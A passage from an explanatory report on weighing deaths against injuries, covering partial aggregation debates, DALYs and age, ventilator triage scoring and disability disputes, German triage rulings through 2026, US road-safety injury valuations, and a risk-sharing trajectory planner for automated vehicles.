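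The economist and philosopher John Broome objects that British hospitals give out headache tablets with money that could cure a few severe illnesses, and that nobody complains. Voorhoeve replies that minor ailments occasionally become serious. A fungal nail infection, for example, can lead to a dangerous infection, and treating everybody may be the cheapest way to prevent the dangerous cases. This is a reason to fund some cheap treatments, but a program would need data on the full range of outcomes for each condition, because an average weight doesn't show the rare severe cases.

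### Rankings that change with the options

The most serious problem for partial aggregation appears when there are more than two options. Replace the broken fingers with lost ones, as in Voorhoeve's own example. He assumes that losing a finger is close enough to paraplegia to count against it, but not close enough to death, and that a billion lost fingers outweigh 1,000 cases of paraplegia. His rule then gives these results:

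| Available options | What the rule selects |
|---|---|
| One life or 1,000 cases of paraplegia | Paraplegia |
| 1,000 cases of paraplegia or a billion fingers | Fingers |
| One life or a billion fingers | Life |
| All three | Paraplegia |

Suppose the health service can prevent either the paraplegia or the lost fingers, and plans to save the fingers. It then discovers that it could save a dying person instead. Under the rule, it should now prevent the paraplegia. The dying person still dies, but the discovery has changed who gets help. Critics including Norcross and Parfit think this is a decisive reason to reject the rule. It also seems odd for the service to spend effort finding out whether it can save someone it won't save anyway.

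Voorhoeve replies with an example about a spare room. You may decline to take in an asylum seeker, because hosting one would be generous but isn't a duty. But if you have promised the room to an old friend, you can't leave it empty just to protect your privacy, though you could give it to the asylum seeker instead. The promise changes what you may do, even if you don't keep it.

The example shows that an option nobody chooses can matter morally. It doesn't remove the difficulty for software, which often compares options two at a time and keeps the winner. With these three options, the result would depend on the order:

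- If the program compares the life with the paraplegia first, the fingers win overall.
- If it compares the life with the fingers first, the paraplegia wins.
- If it compares the paraplegia with the fingers first, the life wins.

A program that followed Voorhoeve's rule would have to consider all the options together, and a missing option could change its choice among the others.

Combining decisions causes similar trouble. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, adapts a problem from the philosopher Joe Horton. In the example, five lost limbs outweigh one death, 1,000 lost fingers outweigh 100 cases of paraplegia, and fingers don't count when a life is at stake. A hospital that makes the two choices separately saves the limbs and the fingers. Suppose it must make a single choice, with the dying person and the 100 facing paraplegia on one side and everyone else on the other.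 The fingers no longer count, so the hospital saves the dying person and the 100, none of whom it would have saved by choosing separately.

Hart thinks we can accept that the importance of a finger can depend on whether a life is at stake, just as a footballer's value to a team depends on the other players. This answers the charge of incoherence. But the same patients could still get different treatment depending on whether administrators ran a program once for each ward or once for the whole hospital, whereas adding DALYs gives the same answer either way.

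When groups have mixed injuries, adding identical people to both sides can reverse the choice if we compare each claim with the strongest one on the opposite side. Tomlin starts with one dying person on one side and ten people facing severe impairment on the other, and supposes that the ten win. He then adds ten people facing mild impairment to each side. Those added to the dying person's side count, because the strongest claim against them is a severe impairment, but those added to the other side don't, because the strongest claim against them is a death. The dying person's side can therefore win. Comparing every claim with the strongest one across both sides avoids this reversal, but Tomlin argues that it also has counterintuitive results.

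Supporters accept these drawbacks mainly because partial aggregation fits many people's judgements about particular cases. Luptakova and Voorhoeve asked 389 British adults to choose between programmes for a fatal illness, paraplegia and a fungal nail infection. About 71% said that no number of nail infections could take priority over 100 cases of the fatal illness, but only 13% said this about paraplegia. Under the researchers' narrower classification, a third of respondents gave answers that fitted partial aggregation and 12% gave answers that fitted full aggregation.

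Another 44% didn't fit any of the main theories, mostly because they gave equal priority to curing 100 people of the fatal illness and 100 people of a less severe condition. The survey is good evidence that few people accept unlimited aggregation, but weaker evidence that people accept Voorhoeve's alternative. It also raises a doubt about the Global Burden of Disease weights. The questions that anchor those weights to death stopped at 10,000 people, so someone who would refuse any number looks the same as someone who thinks the condition is very mild.

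### When nobody knows who will die

People accept small risks of death for modest benefits all the time, for example when they drive to a shop for chocolate. Norcross uses this to defend full aggregation. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would save many lives, and its main drawback would be longer journeys. Most people don't think the government has a duty to impose one, so they seem to accept that convenience for many can outweigh the deaths of a few.

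A natural reply is that drivers choose the risk of a higher speed limit and share its benefits. Norcross points out that the victims also include children, pedestrians and people who die from the extra air pollution. But many of them benefit from fast roads in other ways, and before anyone has died they might accept the higher limit as a reasonable gamble. A baby already drowning in a pond has no such reason to accept Fred's choice.

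Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses a more precise argument from risk to conclude that one death is better than five million day-long headaches. He claims that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, because those risks would kill about five people on average. He also claims that it is better for the five million to run this risk than for all of them to have a headache for a day.

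The second step is plausible for each individual. For a 20-year-old with 60 years left, a one-in-a-million risk of death shortens expected life by about 32 minutes, which many people would give up to avoid a day's headache. Adding up DALYs supports the same choice if the headache's disability weight is above about 0.022, because five deaths amount to 300 DALYs and five million days of headache total about 13,700 years before weighting.

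Someone who accepts partial aggregation has to decide whether to assess claims by people's *prospects* or by *outcomes*. Prospects are what each person can expect before anyone knows the result. On this basis, everyone exchanges a headache for a tiny risk of death, and everyone may reasonably prefer the exchange. Outcomes are how people's lives actually turn out. If the risks are independent, there is a better than 99% chance that at least one person will die, and that person's claim to life makes the headaches irrelevant. Assessing claims by outcomes therefore means rejecting the exchange, and it may also rule out a lot of ordinary driving.

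The prospects approach can go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose Ana will certainly be paralysed unless we expose each of five million other people to a one-in-a-million risk of death. Ana would lose the equivalent of 18 healthy years, while each of the others would lose only 32 minutes of life expectancy. If claims that small don't count, we should protect Ana, even though about five people will probably die as a result. Tomlin reports that the philosopher Michael Otsuka refuses to add up many people's low risks of death to outweigh one person's certain, serious harm.

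Voorhoeve thinks that a plausible theory should consider both prospects and outcomes, though he sets prospects aside when he assesses the Dutch proposal. That seems right, since each alone gives a bad answer in one of these cases. But it leaves open how much weight each should get. The question doesn't arise for a program that adds expected DALYs, because its total doesn't depend on how the risk is spread.

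### How age changes the ratio

On the simplest account, death is bad because it takes away the good life a person would otherwise have had. DALYs follow this account, so a death always counts about 3.3 times as much as lifelong paraplegia in someone of the same age.

The ratio changes a lot when the people differ in age. If everyone would otherwise live to 80, a death at 70 counts as 10 DALYs and paraplegia from age 20 counts as 18. A program that minimised DALYs would therefore let a 70-year-old die to protect a 20-year-old from paraplegia.

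On the same account, the worst time to die is just after birth. Many people doubt this. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues instead that how bad a death is for someone depends on both the life they lose and how strongly their present mind connects to that future. A newborn has no plans, can't look forward to adult life and won't remember being a baby, so on his view these weak connections make its loss smaller.

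The table uses a discount factor of 0.25 for a newborn, purely as an illustration, and none for adults:

| Age | Years left | Lifelong paraplegia | Death, by loss of future life | Death, with McMahan's discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 80 | 24 | 80 | 20 |
| 20 | 60 | 18 | 60 | 60 |
| 70 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

The discount doesn't apply to paraplegia, because a paralysed baby grows into an adult with strong ties to their own life, and the injury affects that adult too. McMahan reasons similarly about injuries before birth. For newborns, the ratio of death to paraplegia then falls from 3.3 to about 0.8, so a program would protect one newborn from paraplegia rather than save another's life.

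If we applied the same numbers to a single baby, we would conclude that death is better than paraplegia, even though a life at 0.7 of full health could be well worth living. McMahan's account describes how strong an individual's present interest in survival is, which isn't enough to determine which of two futures is better for the same child.

Voorhoeve describes a survey of 83 Spanish students who chose between saving ten newborns and treating people with other conditions. The median respondent was willing to prevent 225 cases of a severe, painful condition instead of saving the newborns. Voorhoeve suspects that some students gave newborns a weaker claim to life than they would have given young adults. If so, the answers are a poor guide to how people weigh adult deaths.

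McMahan's discount also depends on the strength of psychological ties rather than age. A program that applied it consistently would give less weight to the deaths of people with advanced dementia and some people with severe intellectual disabilities, however many years they had left.

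## How do triage protocols rank patients when not all can be treated?

Doctors and rescuers who face a shortage usually follow *triage* protocols, which sort patients with a few quick checks or a score, rather than adding up DALYs. "Triage" can mean two different tasks.

Everyday emergency triage ranks patients by urgency. *Endstation Triage* quotes a medical handbook's example of a doctor in a full emergency department who must decide whether to see a patient with an itch or a patient with a cut first. The doctor will treat both, so the only question is who would be harmed more by waiting. The Manchester Triage System, which many British hospitals use, sets target waiting times from zero to four hours.

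When a shortage means some patients will go untreated, triage protocols rank patients mainly by their chance of benefiting from treatment. Urgency is then a poor guide, because the patient in the greatest danger may also be the one treatment is least likely to save.

### Sorting the injured after a disaster

START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which a Californian hospital and fire department developed in the 1980s, is a protocol for accidents with many casualties. A responder spends about a minute on each person and attaches a coloured tag:

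1. Anyone who can walk gets a green tag and waits.
2. If someone isn't breathing, the responder opens the airway. A person who starts breathing gets a red tag, and one who doesn't gets a black tag.
3. Anyone taking more than 30 breaths a minute gets a red tag.
4. So does anyone without a pulse at the wrist.
5. So does anyone who can't follow a simple command, such as "squeeze my hand". Everyone else gets a yellow tag.

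Rescuers treat people with red tags first, then yellow, then green. Hospital staff would normally rush to resuscitate someone who had just stopped breathing. Under START that person gets a black tag, because a responder who spends 20 minutes on one resuscitation can't check anyone else.

START uses no weights for disability, but disability can still affect the tag. A wheelchair user with only a bruised arm can't walk, so they get a yellow tag instead of green. A deaf person who doesn't hear a command may get red. These mistakes move disabled people up the queue, possibly ahead of someone with a worse injury, while similar mistakes in intensive care usually move them down.

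### Ranking three patients for two ventilators

Many ventilator protocols use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores breathing, blood clotting, liver function, circulation, consciousness and kidney function from 0 to 4 each. The total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher total means more organ failure and, on average, a higher risk of death.

The University of Pittsburgh published a model policy in 2020 that converts SOFA scores into priority points and ranks patients with the fewest points first. A score below 6 gives 1 point, 6 to 8 gives 2, 9 to 11 gives 3, and 12 or more gives 4. In its early form, the policy added 2 points for a serious condition likely to shorten life and 4 for one likely to cause death within a year.

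Suppose three patients each need a ventilator and a hospital has only two. Maya was healthy until this illness. Tom has chronic lung disease that will probably shorten his life. Jun has cerebral palsy and has never been able to speak, but has a normal life expectancy.

| Patient | SOFA score | Points for SOFA | Points for long-term outlook | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tom | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
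| Jun | 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Maya gets one of the two ventilators, and Tom and Jun tie for the other. The Pittsburgh policy broke ties by favouring younger age groups, and used a lottery if patients were still tied.

Two of Jun's SOFA points are unrelated to the present illness. SOFA measures consciousness with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives up to 4 points for opening the eyes, 5 for speech and 6 for movement. Someone who is wide awake but makes no speech sounds gets 4 + 1 + 6 = 11 out of 15, which adds 2 points for organ failure to the SOFA score. Without those 2 points, Jun's SOFA score is 7, which lowers the total to 2, and Maya and Jun get the ventilators.

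If the hospital drops the points for long-term outlook but leaves Jun's score uncorrected, Tom comes first, Maya second, and Jun goes without. If it also corrects Jun's score, Tom still comes first, and Maya and Jun tie. The patients' chances of survival are the same throughout. A nurse who knows Jun might notice the error, but a program that calculates SOFA from hospital records would repeat it for every patient who doesn't speak, unless its designers had planned for them.

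Kidney disease can cause a larger error. SOFA gives up to 4 points for a high level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. People on dialysis often have permanently high creatinine, even when their kidneys have not recently worsened. The early Pittsburgh policy also added 2 points for end-stage kidney disease, so a patient could lose priority twice for the same condition.

### How well does SOFA predict who will survive?

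Intensive-care specialists devised SOFA in the 1990s to describe how organ failure develops in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They did not design it to choose between patients.

*Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score* (Raschke, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) tested the score on 675 patients with Covid pneumonia who needed a ventilator. When one patient who died was compared with one who survived, the SOFA score was higher for the one who died 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Age alone did better, at 66%. SOFA is more accurate among intensive-care patients in general, whose conditions vary more. It is weakest at distinguishing between people who are all seriously ill, often with the same disease, which is what a ventilator protocol has to do.

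A score can also be biased against one group. In *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (2021), Ashana, Anesi and colleagues used records from 27 American hospitals and found that SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. The priority categories they tested wrongly left 9.4% of Black patients out of the highest category. SOFA's use of creatinine may be part of the reason, since chronic kidney disease, which raises creatinine, is more common among Black Americans. The same check is hard to run for disabled patients because hospital records often don't show who had a disability before admission.

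SOFA can still be useful despite these results, because even a weak predictor can save more lives than choosing patients at random. But the results are evidence against treating a difference of one or two points as a real difference in prospects, as the Pittsburgh bands do whenever a patient's score moves from 8 to 9.

### Four criteria that are easy to confuse

"Chance of benefit" can refer to four different things.

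| Criterion | What it compares | How disability can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term survival | The chance of surviving the present illness | A score mistakes a stable disability for organ failure, staff assume a poor outlook, or the disability really does make the illness more dangerous |
| Long-term survival | The years a survivor can expect to live | The disability shortens life, or staff assume that it does |
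| Later quality of life | How good a survivor's health will be | The disability itself lowers the rating |
| Resources needed | The days of ventilation or hours of nursing a patient will use | The patient recovers more slowly or needs more help |

Disability affects the third criterion directly and the other three indirectly. QALYs combine the second and third, which is why Omar, who is paralysed, ranked below Rosa for a heart. A protocol that uses only short-term survival would rank the two equally if both were equally likely to survive the operation. Such a protocol counts surviving with paralysis the same as surviving in full health, in effect giving paralysis a disability weight of 0.

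That makes short-term survival the easiest of the four to defend to disabled people, but it doesn't guarantee them an equal chance. A muscle disease that weakens breathing can lower a patient's odds of surviving pneumonia, so an accurate estimate will rank that patient lower. This counts as indirect discrimination unless the extra lives saved justify the disadvantage.

A triage protocol that ignores how long each patient will need scarce equipment may save fewer lives. Suppose one patient has an 80% chance of survival but needs a ventilator for 20 days, while others who keep arriving have a 50% chance and need it for five. Over 20 days, the ventilator could save 0.8 lives on average if the first patient has it, or 4 × 0.5 = 2 if four of the others use it in turn. A hospital that wants to save as many lives as possible therefore has a reason to turn away patients who recover slowly, and some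 of them will recover slowly because of a disability.

### The disputes of 2020

In the United States, *crisis standards of care* are the official rules for allocating treatment when an emergency exceeds a health system's capacity. Many states had written theirs years before Covid. In March 2020, disability organisations found that some of these standards excluded people by diagnosis. An Alabama document from 2010 allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with profound intellectual disability or moderate to severe dementia. Tennessee's plan excluded some people with advanced neuromuscular disease. Washington State's guidance listed patients' usual physical ability and cognition as factors to consider, which affects disabled people without naming a diagnosis.

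The organisations complained to the Office for Civil Rights at the federal health department, which enforces the ban on disability discrimination in federally funded health care. On 28 March the office warned that hospitals must not deny care based on stereotypes, assessments of quality of life, or judgements about a person's relative "worth". In April, Alabama withdrew the old criteria and Pennsylvania revised its guidelines.

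Tennessee's agreement, in June, went further and addressed most of the criteria in the table. The state removed the exclusions based on diagnosis, stopped using long-term life expectancy, and ruled out giving patients lower priority because their disability meant they would need more resources. It told hospitals to adjust SOFA scores where a disability would distort them, which would help Jun. Hospitals also couldn't take away a ventilator that a patient had brought from home.

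The office reached these results by agreement, so no court decided which criteria the law forbids. The complaints were most effective against written exclusions, which anyone could find. Adjusting a SOFA score depends on staff recognising, during an emergency, that the score is misleading.

A similar dispute arose in Britain over the *Clinical Frailty Scale*, which runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill). Geriatricians in Canada developed it for older people, in whom growing dependence often signals declining health and a lower chance of surviving intensive care. On 20 March 2020, NICE told hospitals to assess the frailty of every adult they admitted and to consider whether intensive care was appropriate for those scoring 5 or more. Someone who depends completely on others for personal care scores 7. That can include a healthy 30-year-old with cerebral palsy, even though their need for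 help has not changed since childhood.

Charities and families objected, and lawyers threatened to take NICE to court. Five days after publication, NICE amended the guideline to say that staff should not use the scale for younger people or for anyone with a stable long-term disability, a learning disability or autism. They should assess these patients individually. The amendment corrected a misuse of the scale, but individual assessment lets a doctor's own assumptions about disabled lives influence the decision more. The trauma-centre survey described earlier suggests that these assumptions are often too gloomy.

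### Germany's constitutional ruling

In Germany, nine people brought a constitutional complaint before any hospital had turned them away. Eight of them were disabled and feared that doctors would treat their impairments as signs of a poor outlook. The Federal Constitutional Court refused them an emergency order in July 2020 because it saw no specific risk at the time that intensive care would run out. On 16 December 2021, it ruled in favour of the eight disabled complainants in *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021).

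Germany had no statute on triage. Doctors relied on recommendations from DIVI, an association for intensive care and emergency medicine, which made the patient's likelihood of surviving the acute illness the decisive factor. The court accepted this criterion because it doesn't involve judging the worth of anyone's life. It did not accept ranking patients by long-term survival, because people whose disability shortened their lives, or was wrongly thought to, would regularly come last, and hospitals would be maximising years of life instead of saving patients.

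The court worried that two terms in DIVI's recommendations could lead doctors to consider long-term survival again. The first was "comorbidities", the patient's other illnesses. The recommendations allowed doctors to count these only if they significantly reduced the chance of surviving intensive care, but a DIVI press release from April 2020 also mentioned conditions that shorten life expectancy. A doctor might treat a disability as a comorbidity, or assume that it meant a poor recovery. The second term was "frailty", which the recommendations didn't define. They referred to a frailty scale developed for other purposes, and the court thought people who rely on daily help might too easily get a high score.

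Expert bodies told the court that medical staff work under severe time pressure and often misjudge disabled people's quality of life. The German Medical Association acknowledged that triage decisions may be partly subjective. The judges concluded that disabled people faced a real risk of discrimination in life-and-death decisions and could not protect themselves from it. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, prohibits disadvantaging anyone because of a disability, and the court held that parliament had a duty to act in this situation.

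The court left the method to parliament, which could set criteria, require several people to make each decision, demand written records or improve training. The court also addressed the objection that any criteria would rank human lives. It held that human dignity forbids weighing one life against another, so one patient's survival can't be treated as worth more than another's, but that parliament may still define how to allocate scarce treatment. The distinction is narrow, because a rule that gives the bed to the patient with better odds still determines who is likely to die.

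### Section 5c

Germany's parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The Library of Congress' *Germany* sets out its main rules. Doctors could allocate intensive care only by "current and short-term" probability of survival, and could not consider disability, age or frailty. Two doctors, each with at least two years' experience in intensive care, had to examine the patients independently and agree. The section applied only when a communicable disease had at least partly caused the shortage.

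It also banned *ex-post triage*, taking a ventilator or bed from a patient already using it to give it to someone with better chances. This ban became the most disputed rule. Suppose a patient who has been on a ventilator for two weeks has a 10% chance of survival, and another patient arrives with an 80% chance. Under section 5c, the first patient kept the ventilator for as long as their allocated treatment continued.

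In December 2023, 14 emergency and intensive-care doctors challenged the section with the support of the doctors' union Marburger Bund (*Ärzteverband reicht Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen Triage-Regel ein*). They argued that it forced them into decisions against their professional ethics and conscience. They also thought the survival criterion was contradictory and too imprecise (Aussiedlerbote, *Doctors take action against triage rules before the Federal Constitutional Court*). The charge of imprecision has some merit, since "short-term" could mean surviving until discharge from intensive care, until discharge from hospital, or for a fixed number of days.

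*Für eine Neuregelung der pandemiebedingten Triage* (2024), a post on the German constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, argued that the ban on ex-post triage (taking a bed from one patient to give it to another) made all the other triage rules practically irrelevant. In a pandemic, patients tend to arrive one at a time, so beds go to whoever arrives first. Once the beds are full, doctors compare chances of survival only when a bed becomes free and several people are waiting for it.

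Disability organisations had a strong reason to want the ban anyway. Without it, a disabled patient could never be sure of keeping a bed, because a doctor might at any time judge that somebody else had better prospects. The Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, insists in its April 2026 *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* that doctors must not stop a treatment that still makes medical sense to help another person. It also doubts the comparison itself, and writes of the other patient's "supposedly" better chances. SOFA's poor record with Covid patients gives some support to those doubts, though a gap as wide as that between 10% and 80% is unlikely to be just a scoring error.

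### The annulment of 23 September 2025

The doctors won on other grounds. In an order dated 23 September 2025 and published on 4 November, the court declared section 5c void. It held that the section interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their profession, which includes deciding whether and how to treat a patient. Only a valid law could justify that interference, and the federal parliament had no power to pass this one. The Basic Law lets the 16 states legislate on any matter it does not assign to the federation. Infection control is a federal matter, but the court reasoned that section 5c dealt with the consequences of a pandemic and did not help to fight it.

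Two of the eight judges dissented. The court rejected the claim about freedom of conscience because the doctors had described their work only in general terms, without citing specific decisions. It did not examine whether the survival criterion or the ban on ex-post triage was acceptable in substance. The annulment is retroactive, so section 5c legally never existed, but the duty to protect disabled people that the court announced in 2021 still stands. Verfassungsblog's *Schutzpflicht mit 16 Adressaten* (2025) criticizes the court for first blaming "the legislator" for failing to act and then, four years later, ruling that the body it had blamed was not the responsible legislator.

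In the Ärztekammer Bremen's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), Christina Hillebrecht, president of the regional medical association, welcomed the result. The association's board had opposed the ban on ex-post triage since 2022 because it feared the ban would seriously limit what doctors could do. Hillebrecht regretted that the judges had not discussed the rules themselves, but she saw the order as protecting all areas of medicine from overregulation.

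The immediate effect for disabled people was a loss of protection. In *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025), the Deutscher Behindertenrat warned of a patchwork of state rules. The next day, in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners called for uniform rules, arguing that survival must not depend on where a person lives. They also pointed out that the constitutional ban on disadvantaging disabled people limits doctors' professional freedom.

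Doctors are the right people to estimate whether a patient will survive, and a statute would probably be a poor substitute for their judgement. But clinical training gives them no special authority to decide whether survival should count for more than years of life or quality of life, because that is not a medical question. Professional freedom is therefore a stronger argument against rules on how doctors assess patients than against rules on which criteria they use. Ex-post triage requires both a medical forecast and a moral view about whether a patient already in a bed has a special claim to it.

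### What the states have done since

Progress toward new triage rules has been slow. In a set of parliamentary questions, *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, Wahlen (2025) asked Berlin's government which rules would apply if triage became necessary before new rules were in place. The government named none and replied that there was no triage situation in Berlin. It wanted the same rules in all 16 states but gave no draft or timetable. In January 2026 the opposition Christian Democrats in Bremen's parliament proposed a state law and an interim rule (CDU-Fraktion in der Bremischen Bürgerschaft, *Menschenwürde garantieren*, 2026).

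The states' health ministers discussed the matter in Hanover on 10 and 11 June 2026. According to the public record, the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026), they agreed without opposing votes that a law must protect disabled people from discrimination and give doctors legal certainty. But they did not agree on what it should contain. They decided to commission a legal opinion on whether the states' options are compatible with fundamental rights and the court's rulings, or whether a federal law is needed after all. The opinion should also identify the minimum that a law must regulate and suggest wording.

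Federal regulation may still be possible. The Library of Congress reports that the court mentioned regulating doctor-patient contracts through the General Act on Equal Treatment, Germany's anti-discrimination statute. The federal parliament had explicitly decided against this when it passed section 5c.

Any new law will have to address a demand from the Deutscher Behindertenrat that goes beyond section 5c. Its position paper accepts short-term survival as the only criterion, but only as a threshold. It says that once doctors find that several patients have a real chance of surviving, they should not compare those chances, because prejudice is most likely to enter at that step. The paper also calls for hospitals to have trained patient representatives, give written reasons for each decision, and involve nurses and doctors who aren't treating the patients. It doesn't specify how to choose among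 patients who pass the threshold, which in practice leaves order of arrival or a lottery.

A threshold could lead to many more deaths if the survival estimates are accurate. A hypothetical example has 100 shortages, each with one intensive care bed and two patients who would die without it. With the bed, one patient would have a 90% chance of surviving and the other 20%. Always giving the bed to the patient with the better odds would save about 90 people, while tossing a coin would save about 55. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise that some egalitarians favour, a lottery in which people who would benefit less get a smaller chance. If each patient's chance of winning were proportional to their chance of survival, the patient with the worse odds would get the bed 18% of the time, and about 77 people would survive.

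A lottery loses fewer lives relative to ranking when patients' estimated chances of survival are closer together or less reliable. If two patients' actual chances are 60% and 50%, a coin toss loses only five more lives per 100 such choices than perfect ranking, and a score that often puts the patients in the wrong order would save few of those five. A law could therefore let doctors rank patients when the gap is large and require a lottery when it is small, but it would have to set the threshold.

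## How do safety regulators and automated vehicles trade injury against death?

Road-safety regulators decide whether a better brake or a stronger truck cab is worth its cost by putting a sum of money on preventing a death and counting each injury as a fraction of that sum. Unlike triage staff, who choose between patients in front of them, regulators decide long before a crash, when nobody can name the victims.

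The *value of a statistical life* is what people would together pay for small risk reductions expected to prevent one death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their risk of dying by one in 100,000, the value is 100,000 × $142 = $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives this figure for analyses with 2025 as their base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The value of a statistical life isn't the price of any known person's life, since someone facing certain death would probably pay everything they had to avoid it.

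### The injury table

The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) grades injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal, usually unsurvivable). A person with several injuries gets the level of the worst one, called the maximum AIS or MAIS. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucks and buses, lists the fractions in FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026). Applied to $14.2 million, they give these amounts:

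| Level | Fraction of a death | Value of preventing one injury | Injuries equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 0.003 | $42,600 | 333 |
| 2, moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 | 21.3 |
| 3, serious | 0.105 | $1,491,000 | 9.5 |
| 4, severe | 0.266 | $3,777,200 | 3.8 |
| 5, critical | 0.593 | $8,420,600 | 1.7 |
| 6, maximum | 1 | $14,200,000 | 1 |

Two critical injuries count as 2 × 0.593 = 1.186 deaths, so they outweigh one death. Suppose a change in truck design would prevent ten deaths a year but cause 20 critical injuries to other people. The injuries count as 11.86 deaths, so the change fails the test even if it costs nothing.

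The US Department of Transportation's *Treatment of the Value of Preventing Fatalities and Injuries* (2013) tells analysts to repeat their calculations with the value of preventing a death set at $5.2 million and at $12.9 million. The choice can change whether a safety measure is worth its price, but 20 critical injuries count as 11.86 deaths at either value.

Safety equipment often changes the outcome for a single person. If an airbag lets a driver survive an otherwise fatal crash with critical injuries, that counts as a gain of 1 − 0.593 = 0.407, or about $5.8 million. Unlike some health-state utilities, the table never rates a survivor as worse off than dead, because every survivable injury level has a fraction below 1.

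The table also doesn't adjust for age. A death counts as 1 whether the victim is 20 or 70, so a 70-year-old's death counts for more than a 20-year-old's critical injury, a ranking that DALYs can reverse.

These fractions cover only the loss of life and of quality of life. FMCSA adds medical bills, lost work, legal costs, property damage and traffic delays. In 2023 dollars, the average truck or bus crash that kills someone costs about $15.2 million, and the average crash that injures someone costs about $331,000. One fatal crash therefore costs as much as 46 injury crashes, mainly because minor injuries are so common. The count of injuries at each level is an estimate, because police officers record injuries on a cruder five-step scale and the agency statistically converts their reports into AIS levels.

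### Where the fractions come from

The regulators' fractions match a set of results that Spicer and Miller calculated for the federal highway safety agency in *Uncertainty Analysis of Quality Adjusted Life Years Lost* (2010). Each fraction is the share of a victim's remaining quality-adjusted life that an average injury at that level takes away.

The calculation starts with ratings that four doctors made in the early 1980s. For each type of injury, they estimated the usual loss of mobility, thinking, daily living, freedom from pain, the senses and appearance in the first year, in years two to five, and after that. Spicer and Miller added the ability to work and took utilities for each kind of loss from published surveys. They then combined the losses by multiplication, as the Global Burden of Disease study does for people with two conditions.

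They then averaged the losses over the injuries in American crashes from 2000 to 2006. Crash victims had about 47 years left to live, or 19.28 years when each year counts for 4% less than the one before. The average critical injury took away 11.44 of those 19.28 years, a fraction of 0.593.

That figure is imprecise because survey estimates of how bad each kind of loss was varied. Using the lower and upper quartiles of those estimates instead of the median gives a range of 0.490 to 0.679 for a critical injury. At 0.490, two critical injuries count as 0.98 deaths and no longer outweigh one death. The truck design would also pass, because its 20 injuries would count as 9.8 deaths against the ten it prevents. Three critical injuries outweigh a death anywhere in the range.

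A bigger problem for comparing disabilities is that AIS levels measure the threat to life. Spicer and Miller cite an expert panel's scores for two injuries to the spinal cord in the chest, on a scale where 100 means full function. The more life-threatening injury, at AIS level 5, left people with a score of 85, and the one at level 4 left them with 40. The table gives the level 5 injury more than twice the weight of the level 4 injury, although it takes away much less function. Level 5 also includes both survivors of a torn heart, who may recover well, and people whose spinal cord is completely severed at the neck.

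Burden-of-disease weights don't have this fault, because they describe the lasting condition. They apply to each year lived with that condition, while an AIS fraction averages the bad first months, the recovery and the rest of life. The AIS fractions also depend on which injuries were common in American crashes at the time. When Spicer and Miller compared their figure for level 2 with an older one, 87% of the difference came from the mix of injuries.

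So the weight of 0.589 that the Global Burden of Disease study gives a treated spinal injury at the neck is close to the fraction for a critical injury, but only by coincidence. Patients' own reports give a different figure again. Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort*, used health questionnaires from 29,770 injured people in five countries. They compared the answers with those of the general population of the same age and sex. These are the weights for patients admitted to hospital, a year after the injury:

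| Injury | Burden-of-disease weight (2013) | Weight from patients' reports | Cases equal to one death, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord, at the neck | 0.589 | 0.316 | 1.7 and 3.2 |
| Spinal cord, below the neck | 0.296 | 0.356 | 3.4 and 2.8 |
| Severe brain injury | 0.637 | 0.184 | 1.6 and 5.4 |
| Broken hip | 0.058 | 0.273 | 17 and 3.7 |
| Broken lower leg or ankle | 0.055 | 0.142 | 18 and 7.0 |

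(The last column assumes that the death and the injury cost the same number of years.)

The figure for brain injury is probably too low, since the people with the worst damage are the least likely to complete a questionnaire. The figures for fractures are more persuasive. They matter for automated cars because a planner using the burden-of-disease weights would treat a pedestrian's broken hip as minor, although many patients still have serious difficulties a year later.

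### A planner that shares out risk

An automated car plans its movements many times a second by generating possible *trajectories*, which are paths with a speed at each point. It gives each trajectory a cost and follows the cheapest. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, put the risk to each road user into that cost:

risk = probability of a collision × estimated harm

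A neural network predicts where other people will go, with a margin of uncertainty, and the planner works out how likely the car is to hit them. To estimate harm, it calculates how abruptly a collision would change each party's speed. For two road users A and B with masses *m* and speeds *v*, who meet at an angle α:

change in A's speed = *m*B ÷ (*m*A + *m*B) × √(*v*A² + *v*B² − 2 × *v*A × *v*B × cos α)

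When a 1,500-kilogram car hits a standing 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the pedestrian's speed changes by 1,500 ÷ 1,575 × 10 = 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. An S-shaped curve then converts the change in speed and the part of the vehicle hit into a harm score between 0 and 1. Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to fit one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. If the harm score is 0.4 and the chance of a collision is 2%, the risk is 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008.

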